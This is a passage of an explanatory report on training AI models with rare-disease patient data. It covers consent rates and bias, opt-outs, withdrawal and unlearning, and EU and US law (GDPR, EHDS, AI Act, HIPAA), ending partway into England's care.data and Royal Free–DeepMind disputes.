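The European registry for rare eye diseases, REDgistry, requires explicit consent, as does RETgistry, a related registry for images of the retina. A patient's record can therefore enter the two French databases without a signature but should not be passed on to either of these registries. The tool that will copy data from FREDD to REDgistry will have to leave out anyone who has not signed, including people who were never asked. For the rarest diseases, complete data matter most in the European registry, because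 one country may have only a handful of patients.

It is also hard to write one consent form that every hospital in Europe can use. Landi and colleagues describe how ethics committees responded to an earlier form sent by the European networks. Of the 34 that replied in full, 10 said the registry needed no ethics approval, 17 accepted the form unchanged, 6 accepted it after additions, and 1 wanted the full procedure for a clinical trial. Committees in the same country sometimes disagreed. Landi and colleagues also leave open how a registry's consent forms will fit with the European Health Data Space, the EU's planned opt-out system for sharing health data.

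### What patients agree to

In *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026) report that staff at a German university hospital gave 390 outpatients with inflammatory rheumatic diseases, such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, a broad consent form for a European platform that combines patients' records for research. Of these, 292 (75 per cent) signed, and one withdrew five months later. Of the remaining 291, 228 agreed to all eight items on the form, which is 78 per cent of those who signed and 58 per cent of those who received it.

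The consent covers data the clinic collects over the next five years, after which the clinic must ask again. Researchers may keep using the collected data for 30 years. Patients receive no share of any commercial profit.

Permission to tell patients' other doctors that they were taking part was the item with the least support, at 87 per cent. The main item, which covered use by universities, drug companies and makers of medical devices, had 97 per cent. Patients could only accept or refuse the whole item, so the figure does not show that 97 per cent were happy with commercial use. The evidence on AI is even weaker. Richter and colleagues report that patients accepted analysis by AI, but acknowledge that the form did not discuss it in depth.

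They also say their result may be an upper limit. The patients had been ill for a median of 12 years, attended a specialist centre, and could talk to a member of staff for up to 15 minutes. Those who declined had not read the form. Their reasons included lack of time and lack of interest in research. Some took the form home and never returned it.

Surveys that ask about each kind of user separately find much less support for sharing with companies. In *Sharing health data for research purposes*, a telephone survey of 1,308 people in Germany in 2022, 91 per cent would share anonymised data with German universities, 51 per cent with universities worldwide and about 30 per cent with drug companies. *Health data sharing in Germany* reports lower figures from another survey, in which 43 per cent would share data with public research institutions and 29 per cent with private ones, while 66 per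 cent would not share with technology companies. The promise of anonymity in the first survey may explain part of the difference, but hospitals can rarely make that promise honestly to someone with a rare disease.

Support for training AI is also fairly low in Britain. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes a survey of 1,279 adults in May 2026, in which 35 per cent supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools and 45 per cent supported using it for research. People may not realise that the two uses overlap. *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* describes a South Korean survey in which 73 per cent were willing to provide medical records for health AI and 64 per cent were willing to provide genetic data.

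Patients with rare diseases tend to be more willing than most people to share data, according to research that Beluffi-Marin and colleagues cite. But how a hospital asks them can matter more than how willing they are. In *Implementing electronic informed consent in rare disease genomics*, Ekholm, Augustinsson and colleagues (2025) sent letters to 2,244 people in Sweden, made up of patients whose whole genomes had been sequenced and their relatives, asking them to let researchers use the data. Only 18.6 per cent gave consent online.

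In Stockholm, the team wrote to 40 families, and only one completed the online process for both parents and the child. Parents said it took too long because they had to create separate accounts for themselves and each child. Staff then telephoned another 210 families and offered paper forms. Of the 250 families, 148 (59 per cent) joined.

A separate Swedish study recruited families of children with undiagnosed conditions, mainly through patient organisations, which held information sessions. Of 101 families, 95 consented using the same online system. These families had searched for a diagnosis for years and were probably keener than most to take part, so the sessions do not explain the whole difference. Even so, a low response to a letter is poor evidence that families object.

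### Who is missing from the data

Consent bias occurs when the people who agree differ from those who refuse or never reply. de Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of the reuse of health records. On average, 84 per cent of people consented when they had to opt in. In the only study that used opt-out alone, 96.8 per cent of people stayed in. The fairest comparison comes from one Australian study that tried both methods with parents when linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Participation was 21 per cent with opt-in and 95.6 per cent with opt-out.

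At those rates, 168 of the 800 patients with the invented disease would remain under opt-in and 765 under opt-out. The margin of error in the earlier enzyme example would be about 7 percentage points with 168 patients and 3.5 with 765. A single hospital would keep about 4 of its 20 patients under opt-in.

In the review, people who opted in were more likely to be men and to have more education and higher incomes. But in the German rheumatology clinic, women agreed to more items than men, and education made no difference. Researchers therefore can't assume they know who is missing from the data.

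Suppose 8 of a hospital's 20 patients are severely ill, and 3 of those 8 are too unwell to return the consent form. Everyone else agrees. The data then contain 5 severe cases among 17 patients, or 29 per cent instead of 40. If the same thing happens at all forty hospitals, the pool has 200 severe cases among 680 patients, which is still 29 per cent. Pooling reduces the margin of error to about 3 points but doesn't correct the figure. A model trained on that pool would also underestimate how often patients become severely ill.

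Refusals do less damage to a study when they are random. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical study of 10 million people, designed to detect a rise in a cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's records, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78 per cent if 5 per cent of people opted out at random, and to 71 per cent if 20 per cent did.

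They also show that opt-outs can make unrelated conditions appear linked. Suppose anxiety has no effect on the risk of a certain cancer. If half of the people with both conditions opted out, but only 5 per cent of everyone else did, the remaining records would make people with anxiety appear to have roughly half the cancer risk of people without it.

Researchers usually can't correct for this. *National data opt out programme*, a study of maternity statistics in England, explains that the usual methods for filling in missing data need other facts about the same people, but an opt-out removes the whole record. In its simulation, statistics on less common outcomes were the worst affected.

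### England's national opt-out

Since May 2018, people in England have been able to stop the NHS using their confidential patient information for research and planning. They can do this through the NHS App, online, or by telephone, email or post. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* page, the choice stays on the system after the person dies.

The share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.8 to 5.0 per cent in June 2021, during a dispute over a planned collection of GP records. It was 5.4 per cent in November 2024 and 5.62 per cent at the end of May 2026. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 60,000 more people, roughly 0.1 per cent of the population, opted out over four months in 2026. If people with the invented disease opted out at the national rate, the forty hospitals would lose about 45 of their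 800 patients.

Tazare and colleagues found that the opt-out rate in June 2021 was 11.4 per cent in Oldham but 2.3 per cent in Doncaster, and 5.5 per cent among women but 4.4 per cent among men. They cite an earlier analysis suggesting that a few GP practices had opted patients out by default. England also has a separate opt-out that stops data from leaving the GP practice, and medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) reports that fewer than ten practices account for 10 per cent of those opt-outs. Some missing records may therefore reflect how a practice handled opt-outs more than what its patients wanted.

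The national opt-out does not apply to anonymised data, to data that a patient has explicitly agreed to share, or to the National Disease Registration Service, which collects records of cancers, birth defects and rare diseases. *High-cost drug patient data*, a page from an NHS hospital trust, explains that the trust must give the rare-disease register the NHS number and date of birth of patients who receive expensive drugs for rare diseases. The register has legal permission to use these details without consent. A patient who has used the national opt-out may therefore still be on the rare-disease register, and has to apply separately to leave it.

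In the May 2026 survey, 27 per cent of respondents believed they had opted out, about five times the official rate, and 36 per cent had not known that they could. Even allowing for an unusual sample, many of those who think they have opted out probably haven't. The Markup's *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (2026) reports a similar problem in the United States, where medical providers often tell patients they can opt out but don't explain how.

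### Children and relatives

About 80 per cent of rare diseases are genetic, and almost 70 per cent of those appear in childhood, according to the European Economic and Social Committee. Parents therefore often make the first decision about consent. In the Swedish project, consent for a child was valid only once every legal guardian had signed, and the study had leaflets for children aged 6 to 10 and 11 to 17.

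Landi and colleagues worked with about 26 young patients on a form that lets 12- to 17-year-olds give their own agreement alongside their parents' consent. The workshops emphasised a child's "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not make certain irreversible choices for them. The participants raised commercial use as one such choice and wanted an ethics committee to consider each case. Only one of the 38 ethics committees that received the earlier registry form had asked for material written for children.

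Parents' consent should not last for ever, so hospitals need to ask again when the patient grows up. In England, people can set their own national opt-out from the age of 13 (*Keeping patient data safe / National Opt out*, a GP practice's leaflet, 2025). By the time a child who joined a registry at 3 turns 18, the family may have moved and the hospital may have no current address. If the hospital gets no reply, it should stop using the record under an opt-in system, which would remove patients whose childhood histories are especially useful. An opt-out system could let it keep using the record, even if the patient never knew the record existed.

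Genetic data also reveal facts about relatives. Some diseases appear only in people who inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. If a child has such a disease, both parents almost certainly carry a faulty copy, and each healthy brother or sister has a two-in-three chance of carrying one. The Swedish team let each parent decide separately about their own sample, but half of each parent's genome is in the child's data anyway. Giving every relative a veto would let one person block research that might help the patient, so the usual compromise is to warn the patient, or the parents, about what the data could reveal.

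### Withdrawing from a trained model

Deleting a record from a pool is fairly simple if the data are pseudonymised. If they are anonymous, nobody can find the record, so the patient can no longer withdraw it. Managers who rebuild their database regularly, as the Israeli team does every quarter, can drop withdrawn patients at the next rebuild. Some systems only stop new data from arriving, without deleting what they already hold. When an English patient opts out, for example, the research database CPRD receives nothing new about that person, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*.

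None of this changes a model that developers have already trained. The only certain remedy is to retrain it from scratch without the patient's record, which is quite practical for a small model. If patients with the invented disease withdrew at the same rate as in the German clinic, where 1 of 292 did so in about a year, the forty hospitals would lose two or three of their 800 patients a year. They could retrain once a year and leave out everyone who had withdrawn since the last version.

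Retraining after withdrawals is harder for large models. At the same rate, about 1,000 of the 106 million patients whose records trained Comet would withdraw every day. In federated learning, all the hospitals would have to take part in the retraining. The coordinator can't simply subtract one hospital's old update, because every later round built on it, and with secure aggregation the coordinator never saw it.

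Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing patients into groups, training a separate model on each group, and combining the models' predictions. When a patient withdraws, they retrain only the model for that patient's group. This works poorly for rare diseases. If the developers divided the 800 patients into 20 groups of 40, about one group in eight would have no patient with the rash that affects 1 patient in 20. If each hospital were its own group, each model would again be trained on only 20 patients, and pooling would achieve much less.

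A quicker option is approximate removal, which researchers call unlearning. Developers adjust the finished model's weights to cancel the record's influence. They can estimate how the weights would have differed without the record, or briefly train the model to do worse on it. This takes a small fraction of the computing that full retraining needs.

It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. If one membership inference attack fails afterwards, another might still succeed. The audits with planted letters averaged results over many patients, but a correct guess for a single patient is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that remembers nothing still guesses the right letter half the time. Unlearning can also make the model less accurate for other patients, because the weights that store information about one patient's rash may also help it recognise rashes in others. Someone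 with both the old and new versions of the model can look for the cases where the two versions' predictions differ most, which may reveal who withdrew, especially if that person had an unusual disease.

Differential privacy would reduce the problem in advance, but it would make the model worse on rare cases. For a rare disease, the most that hospitals can honestly promise is probably to delete the record now, leave it out of every later version of the model, and stop using the old model by a stated date. They can keep that promise only if they control every copy of the model, which is another reason not to publish its weights.

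## What do European and American law allow?

European law treats a coded patient record as personal data as long as the hospital can trace it to the patient, and so restricts its use. American federal law stops protecting a hospital record once the hospital has removed certain details, and companies may then train models on it without asking the patient. From March 2029, a new EU system will require hospitals to supply records for approved projects, including AI training, unless the patient has opted out.

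### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Health data belong to a special category that organisations may use only if one of a list of exceptions applies. The data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use, also needs one of six ordinary legal grounds. A hospital that wants to train a model on health data therefore needs both an exception and a legal ground.

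Explicit consent is one of the exceptions for health data. Another allows scientific research without consent, provided that EU or national law permits it and sets safeguards. So far that law has been mostly national, so the rules differ between countries. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets a hospital reuse its own patients' records for research without consent but generally forbids sharing them with others. Such a rule suits federated learning better than a central pool, although the Swedish heart-failure project showed that a regulator may treat model updates as patient data too.

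A public hospital can often rely on its public task as the ordinary ground, while a company is more likely to claim a "legitimate interest". *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of national privacy regulators, sets out three steps for that claim. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that patients' interests and rights do not outweigh it. The second step includes asking whether a less intrusive method would work. A company that proposed pooling the records of the 800 patients with the invented disease in one place might have to explain why federated learning would not work.

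The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data. Researchers who receive records from someone else do not have to contact every patient if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect patients' interests, for instance by publishing information about the project.

### When is a trained model anonymous?

Data protection law does not restrict the sharing of an anonymous model. If the model still contains personal data, every organisation that uses it needs a legal ground, and patients keep rights over it. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The board answered in December that it does not, and that regulators must judge each model separately.

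The test has two parts. Using reasonable means, a person must have only an insignificant chance of

1. extracting personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself, and
2. obtaining such data from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators decide what counts as reasonable by looking at the training data, how the developer has released the model, what other information an attacker could get, the time and money an attack would take, and the available technology. They should also consider people who were never meant to have the model. Restricting the model to forty hospitals would therefore help, but the hospitals would still have to consider what could happen if one of them lost a copy.

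Both parts of the test must hold for every person in the training data, which makes it much harder to pass for a rare disease. The average result could be reassuring, like the one in the 2026 audit with planted letters, even if the model had completely memorised the data of a few such patients. Developers would probably need to test those patients' data separately, but there are too few of them for a precise result.

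A model cannot count as anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people in its training data. This probably rules out a diagnostic tool that shows doctors the most similar earlier patients. For other models, the EDPB lists evidence of anonymity that a developer can offer, such as steps to limit the data collected, make patients harder to identify and resist known attacks.

The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, a hospital that adopts it should first make an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Because this gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, regulators have reason to examine such claims closely.

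### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns a bank, but it also affects hospitals that send coded records to others. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised (coded) form. Commenters complained that the SRB had not told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed.

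The court ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal data for the recipient, but they remain personal data for the organisation that collected them. The SRB therefore had to inform people of who would receive their comments, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) calls this reading "relative" because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

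The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. Whether the GDPR applies to a university that receives hospital data depends heavily on the disease. A hospital might send a table of patients with a common disease, giving only a code, sex, ten-year age band and test results. The university may be unable to identify anyone, in which case the GDPR might not apply to its work. A table with the same columns for the invented disease would describe 20 people from a known hospital, some of whom may have posted their stories online. The university could probably identify a few of them, so it should assume that the GDPR applies. In both cases the hospital has to tell patients that it shares such data.

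### Has the definition of personal data changed?

The GDPR's definition of personal data had not changed by early December 2026, although the European Commission has tried to change it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One amendment would have specified in the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation merely because another organisation can identify the person.

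That resembles the court's ruling, but the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal went further. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. National governments also opposed it, and in October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Talks on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

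Two other parts of the package could matter more to hospitals. The governments' position would allow AI training on sensitive data under new safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls this change "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. The Commission also proposed the GDPR's first definition of scientific research (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). The main exception for using health data without consent depends on that term, so the breadth of the definition could determine whether companies can rely on the exception for product development.

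### The European Health Data Space

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which covers the use of health data in patients' own care and its secondary use. For secondary use, a single procedure replaces separate negotiations with each hospital.

**Supplying the data.** Hospitals and other data holders must make listed kinds of data available on request, including electronic health records, insurance claims, disease registries, biobank data, genetic data and clinical trial results. Individual researchers and businesses with fewer than ten staff are normally exempt. Each holder describes its datasets in a public catalogue and checks the description at least once a year.

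Each country appoints at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications for access. Universities, companies and individuals can apply. An applicant who wants data from several countries fills in one application, which goes to the access body in each. The bodies may recognise one another's permits but do not have to, so a refusal in one country would remove that country's patients from the project.

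Before granting a permit, the access body checks that the purpose is on the permitted list, that the project needs the data it asks for, and that the applicant has suitable expertise and safeguards. The list includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including in AI systems, as part of research meant to benefit patients, health professionals or health managers. Applicants get anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose. If they show that it is not, they get pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key.

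**Working with the data.** Researchers use the records in a secure data environment, which the regulation calls a "secure processing environment". Access bodies must check every download and let out only non-personal data. A developer could therefore take away a model trained there only if it was anonymous, presumably as judged by the EDPB's test. For a model of the invented disease, this check could be a bigger obstacle than the permit.

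The regulation bans using the data for advertising, for developing harmful products such as tobacco, or for making decisions that harm the people concerned. It also bans using the data to refuse them insurance or credit, raise their premiums, or discriminate against them in job offers. A company that breaks these rules, takes personal data out of the environment or tries to identify patients faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital that holds data back to obstruct a project faces a daily penalty.

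Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. But an opt-out affects only permits that an access body approves afterwards. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so if a patient opts out the day after approval, their records could remain in that project for up to 20 years. National law may let public bodies, or others carrying out public health tasks, use the records of people who have opted out if they cannot get the data any other way in time.

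The system comes into force in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have adopted the detailed rules for secondary use |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits, the opt-out and access to most kinds of data, including health records and registries. For care, exchange of patient summaries and prescriptions between countries |
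| 26 March 2031 | Access to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social, environmental and behavioural factors. For care, exchange of images, laboratory results and discharge reports |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network for secondary use |

The delay for genetic data is a problem for work on rare diseases, since most are genetic. In the first two years, a developer could get a patient's diagnosis from the hospital record but would have no right under the EHDS to the genome that might confirm it.

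The detailed rules were still incomplete in late 2026, and those for care seem to have moved faster than those for secondary use. In September, the EU set rules for identifying patients and health workers who use MyHealth@EU, the network for exchanging records between countries (Macdonald, 2026, *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange*). Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) reports a further step in November on how countries will share clinical data. For secondary use, the Commission asked for comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the access bodies (forschungsdaten.info, *EU-Kommission*). Other rules due by March 2027 cover application forms, secure environments and dataset quality labels.

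### Data quality under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets quality standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems, even when the data were obtained lawfully. These systems include most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from, how they cleaned and labelled the data, any gaps, and whether the data are likely to cause bias. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where the system will be used.

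These duties strengthen the case for pooling records. A developer with 20 patients from one hospital would struggle to show that those patients represent everyone with the disease. But pooling records from forty hospitals would also raise questions about wrong codes and whether the model had learned to recognise specialist centres. If as many codes were wrong as in the earlier example, the developer could not call the labels largely free of errors without checking them.

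The duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Lawmakers finished this part well ahead of the GDPR part. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. The second applies to AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, which would normally include a diagnostic model sold as a medical device. Systems built only for research are exempt.

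The EHDS should make some of this paperwork easier. Publicly funded datasets must carry a label describing their completeness, accuracy, coverage and checks for bias, and the Commission must take Article 10 into account when it designs the label. But access to records under the EHDS begins more than a year after the first of the AI Act's dates, so the first developers to fall under these duties will need other sources of data.

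### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

The main American health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and companies that handle records on their behalf. It does not cover everyone who holds health data. For example, it usually does not apply to a fitness app that a person downloads.

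Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify a record in one of two ways. The first, called safe harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must reduce dates to the year, put everyone aged 90 or over into one group, and remove any place smaller than a state. It may keep the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

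Safe harbor does not require hospitals to remove the diagnosis, however rare the disease. An average three-digit ZIP area has roughly 370,000 residents, of whom about seven would have the invented disease. Even if every patient were between 20 and 60 years old, about nine in ten would be the only patient of their sex and exact age in their area. A hospital could still publish each patient's diagnosis, sex, age and three-digit ZIP code under safe harbor. Knowing in general that researchers have re-identified people in other datasets does not count as the "actual knowledge" that would prevent this.

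Safe harbor can also remove data that a model needs. A model that predicts how quickly a disease progresses needs the time between events, and a tool like GestaltMatcher needs photographs of faces. Some projects, such as MIMIC-IV, shift each patient's dates instead of removing them.

The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that there is a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The rule does not define "very small" numerically or require experts to hold a licence. This route is more flexible, since an expert might let a project keep exact dates if it removed the ZIP code. It is also better for a rare disease, because the expert has to consider what makes these particular patients recognisable.

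Under either route, HIPAA no longer applies to the data, so the hospital can give them away or sell them without the patient's consent, and the recipient can train a commercial model on them. HIPAA does not forbid recipients outside the health system from trying to identify the patients, so careful hospitals forbid it by contract. The hospital may keep a code that links each record back to the patient, as long as the code is not derived from the patient's details and the hospital does not share the key. In Europe, a file with such a code would be pseudonymised, but it would still be personal data for the hospital.

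The American rule gives hospitals a clear standard they can apply without waiting for a regulator. Its main weakness is that safe harbor uses the same list of 18 details for everyone. Removing those details protects a patient with asthma tolerably well, but it poorly protects someone who is one of seven people in an area with the same rare disease.

### Research rules, state laws and changes in 2026

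Researchers who need identifiable records can instead ask patients for written permission, or ask an ethics or privacy board to waive it. The board must find that the project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver and the identifiable data. Researchers can also ask for a "limited data set", which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers but keeps dates, towns and full ZIP codes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

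A separate set of federal rules, the Common Rule, protects people who take part in government-funded research and normally requires consent and ethical review. But if researchers cannot readily work out who the patients are, the work does not count as research on human subjects, and the Common Rule requires neither. Neither set of federal rules applies to de-identified records.

State laws can be stricter than HIPAA. California requires contracts for the sale or licensing of de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification, and Texas forbids re-identification without the person's consent. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires many organisations outside HIPAA to get consent before they collect or share more health data than they need to provide a service. The act exempts data de-identified to HIPAA's standard, so it would not stop the forty hospitals from pooling such records.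 Several states also have their own rules on genetic data.

Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare organisations to keep the electronic health records they control physically within the United States. Since February 2026, organisations have also had to comply with revised federal rules on drug and alcohol treatment records. The revisions bring these rules closer to HIPAA and adopt its standard for de-identification. Hospitals used to leave these records out of many research datasets because the old rules were so strict.

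### Forty hospitals under both systems

The table compares the EHDS procedure with the usual American one for a company that wants to train a model on the records of all 800 patients with the invented disease.

| Question | EU, from March 2029 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hospitals take part? | Yes, if the access body approves | No, each hospital decides |
| Can patients refuse? | They can opt out of future projects | Federal law gives them no right to refuse once the data are de-identified |
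| Where does training happen? | In a secure data environment | Wherever the contract allows |
| Can the company take the model away? | Only if the model is anonymous | Yes, unless the contract forbids it |
| Is there a legal ban on using the data for insurance or advertising? | Yes | Not under HIPAA once the data are de-identified |

Until 2029, European hospitals have to use the older rules. If the forty hospitals are in ten countries, the company needs a legal ground in each country, and perhaps forty ethics decisions and forty contracts. Under the EHDS, it would submit one application. The access bodies would have three months to decide, the hospitals three months to deliver the data, and the access bodies two more to prepare it, for a total of eight months. Extensions could bring this to 14 months, about as long as Germany's counting studies took, but the company would get patient-level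 records, not just counts.

Federated learning fits the EHDS less well. Countries can designate hospitals as trusted data holders that run their own secure environments, and a model could in principle move between them. But if each model update counted as a download, someone would have to check 2,000 updates for 50 rounds of training at 40 hospitals. The EHDS procedure seems better suited to pooling data in one secure environment, which the Commission may provide for data from several countries.

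In the United States, the company could sign a contract with each hospital to handle records on the hospital's behalf. It could then receive the identifiable records, link those that belong to the same person, and de-identify the result with an expert's help. The expert might ask it to drop the hospitals' names and group the patients' ages. The contracts have to allow all of this, but the company does not need a regulator's approval, and nobody has to tell the patients. The company can also use the de-identified records for other products if its contracts allow it.

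The American procedure is likely to be faster if all the hospitals agree, but that is a demanding requirement for a rare disease. If ten of forty hospitals refused, the project would lose about 200 patients. Refusals are likely, judging by the earlier survey of European databases. The EHDS duty to supply data should therefore matter most for the rarest diseases, where other hospitals cannot make up for a missing one.

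Under the European procedure, the company would also have to tell the access body if it noticed that someone in the pool appeared to have an undiagnosed disease. The access body would inform the hospital, and national law would determine how the hospital tells the patient or the patient's doctor. An American hospital that had kept its linking code could also trace the patient, but only if the company chose to report the finding or the contract required it to.

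### Sending records across the Atlantic

Pooling the records of European and American patients would be especially valuable for a disease that affects 1 person in a million, but the GDPR lets personal data leave the EU only under certain conditions. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the other country protects data adequately. The current decision for the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, covers only organisations that sign up to its principles, and most non-profit hospitals and universities are not eligible to join. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. The EU's General Court upheld the current one in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

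Hospitals and universities therefore usually rely on standard contract clauses written by the Commission, and assess whether American law would undermine them. US federal agencies such as the National Institutes of Health generally cannot sign these clauses, because they would have to accept the authority of European courts and regulators. A patient can give explicit consent to a particular transfer, but collecting that consent is impractical for years of records from forty hospitals.

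EDPS v SRB may help some projects if the American recipient cannot identify anyone in a coded dataset. But the data are still personal data for the European hospital that sends them, and it is not settled whether the transfer rules then apply in full. Few lawyers would advise a hospital to rely on this argument to send data on 20 patients with a rare disease.

The EHDS also normally requires access bodies to keep personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision, and national governments may add further conditions. Even anonymous data can count as "highly sensitive" if they concern so few people, or people so widely scattered, that transferring the data abroad creates a risk of re-identification. Data on rare diseases fit this description closely. The Commission can set extra protective measures for highly sensitive data.

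Organizations based outside the EU can apply only if their country joins HealthData@EU, which is possible from 2035, or if the Commission finds that their country gives EU applicants access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. The United States has no national access body, so American applicants may wait a long time. An American company's European subsidiary could probably apply, but like all applicants it would have to work in the secure environment.

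Transfers from the United States to Europe face fewer federal limits. HIPAA does not forbid sending records abroad, although the Texas storage rule might affect some copies. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, even if the data are de-identified, so it would cover a dataset of 800 patients only if the pool also included a large comparison group. Europe is not on the list, but an American organisation that sells or licenses such data to a European buyer must include a contract term forbidding the buyer to pass them to those countries.

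American records can also gain protection when they reach Europe. The GDPR covers personal data that an organisation in the EU uses for its work, wherever the patients live. Records that an American hospital de-identified under safe harbor could therefore count as personal data at a European rare-disease centre if its doctors could work out who the patients were.

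## Why have shared-data projects in England been paused or disputed?

Most of the English disputes have been about who gave permission to use the records, for what purpose, and which company would handle them. Few started with a leak. Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of about 57 million people, has been on hold since June 2025, although no one has reported any record leaving the NHS's secure data environment. In the UK Biobank case, data did get out, but the participants had volunteered.

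### Confidentiality and GP records

English hospitals and doctors must follow both data protection law, which since Brexit has been a British version of the GDPR, and the duty of confidence, which judges developed through court rulings. Under the duty of confidence, someone who receives information in confidence must not pass it on unless the person agrees, the law requires it, or the public interest clearly outweighs the breach. Staff treating a patient can assume the patient agrees to them sharing the information needed for that treatment, but they can't assume the patient agrees to them sharing it for research.

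Researchers who need identifiable records and cannot practicably ask every patient for consent can apply to use them without it under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications after advice from an independent committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Approval lifts the duty of confidence for that project, but data protection law still applies. The health secretary can also direct NHS England to collect data, and NHS England can then require hospitals and family doctors (GPs) to supply it.

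The duty of confidence is much weaker for de-identified records. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that pharmacists did not breach it by passing on prescription data without patients' names. So a project can respect this duty and still break data protection law, which covers coded records if someone could trace them back to a patient.

Each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records. These are usually the fullest records because they follow a person from one hospital to the next. They are also especially useful for rare diseases because English GPs record diagnoses in SNOMED CT, which has an exact code for most rare diseases, while hospitals use ICD-10, which does not. England has more than 6,000 practices, so a national dataset needs either their cooperation or a direction that overrides them. The doctors' trade union, the British Medical Association (BMA), and the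 Royal College of GPs (RCGP) are therefore involved in most of these disputes.

### care.data, 2013 to 2016

Under care.data, NHS England planned to copy coded information from every GP record each month and link it to hospital records in a central pool. Patients could object, but the leaflet NHS England sent to households in January 2014 contained no opt-out form, and a BBC poll found that fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it.

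The following month, newspapers reported that an NHS body had supplied a society of insurance actuaries with hospital data on 47 million patients. The data did not include names, but few patients would have expected insurers to have it. The national body that held the hospital data also failed for a long time to act on objections to sharing from about 700,000 people.

The government delayed care.data several times and closed it in July 2016. On the same day Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the government on confidentiality, published a review recommending a simpler choice for patients, which became the national data opt-out. The actuaries' data raised a real privacy concern, but most of the anger was about a plan that patients had barely heard of.

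### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In late 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. The trust wanted to test Streams, a phone app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys may be failing. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and used no AI.

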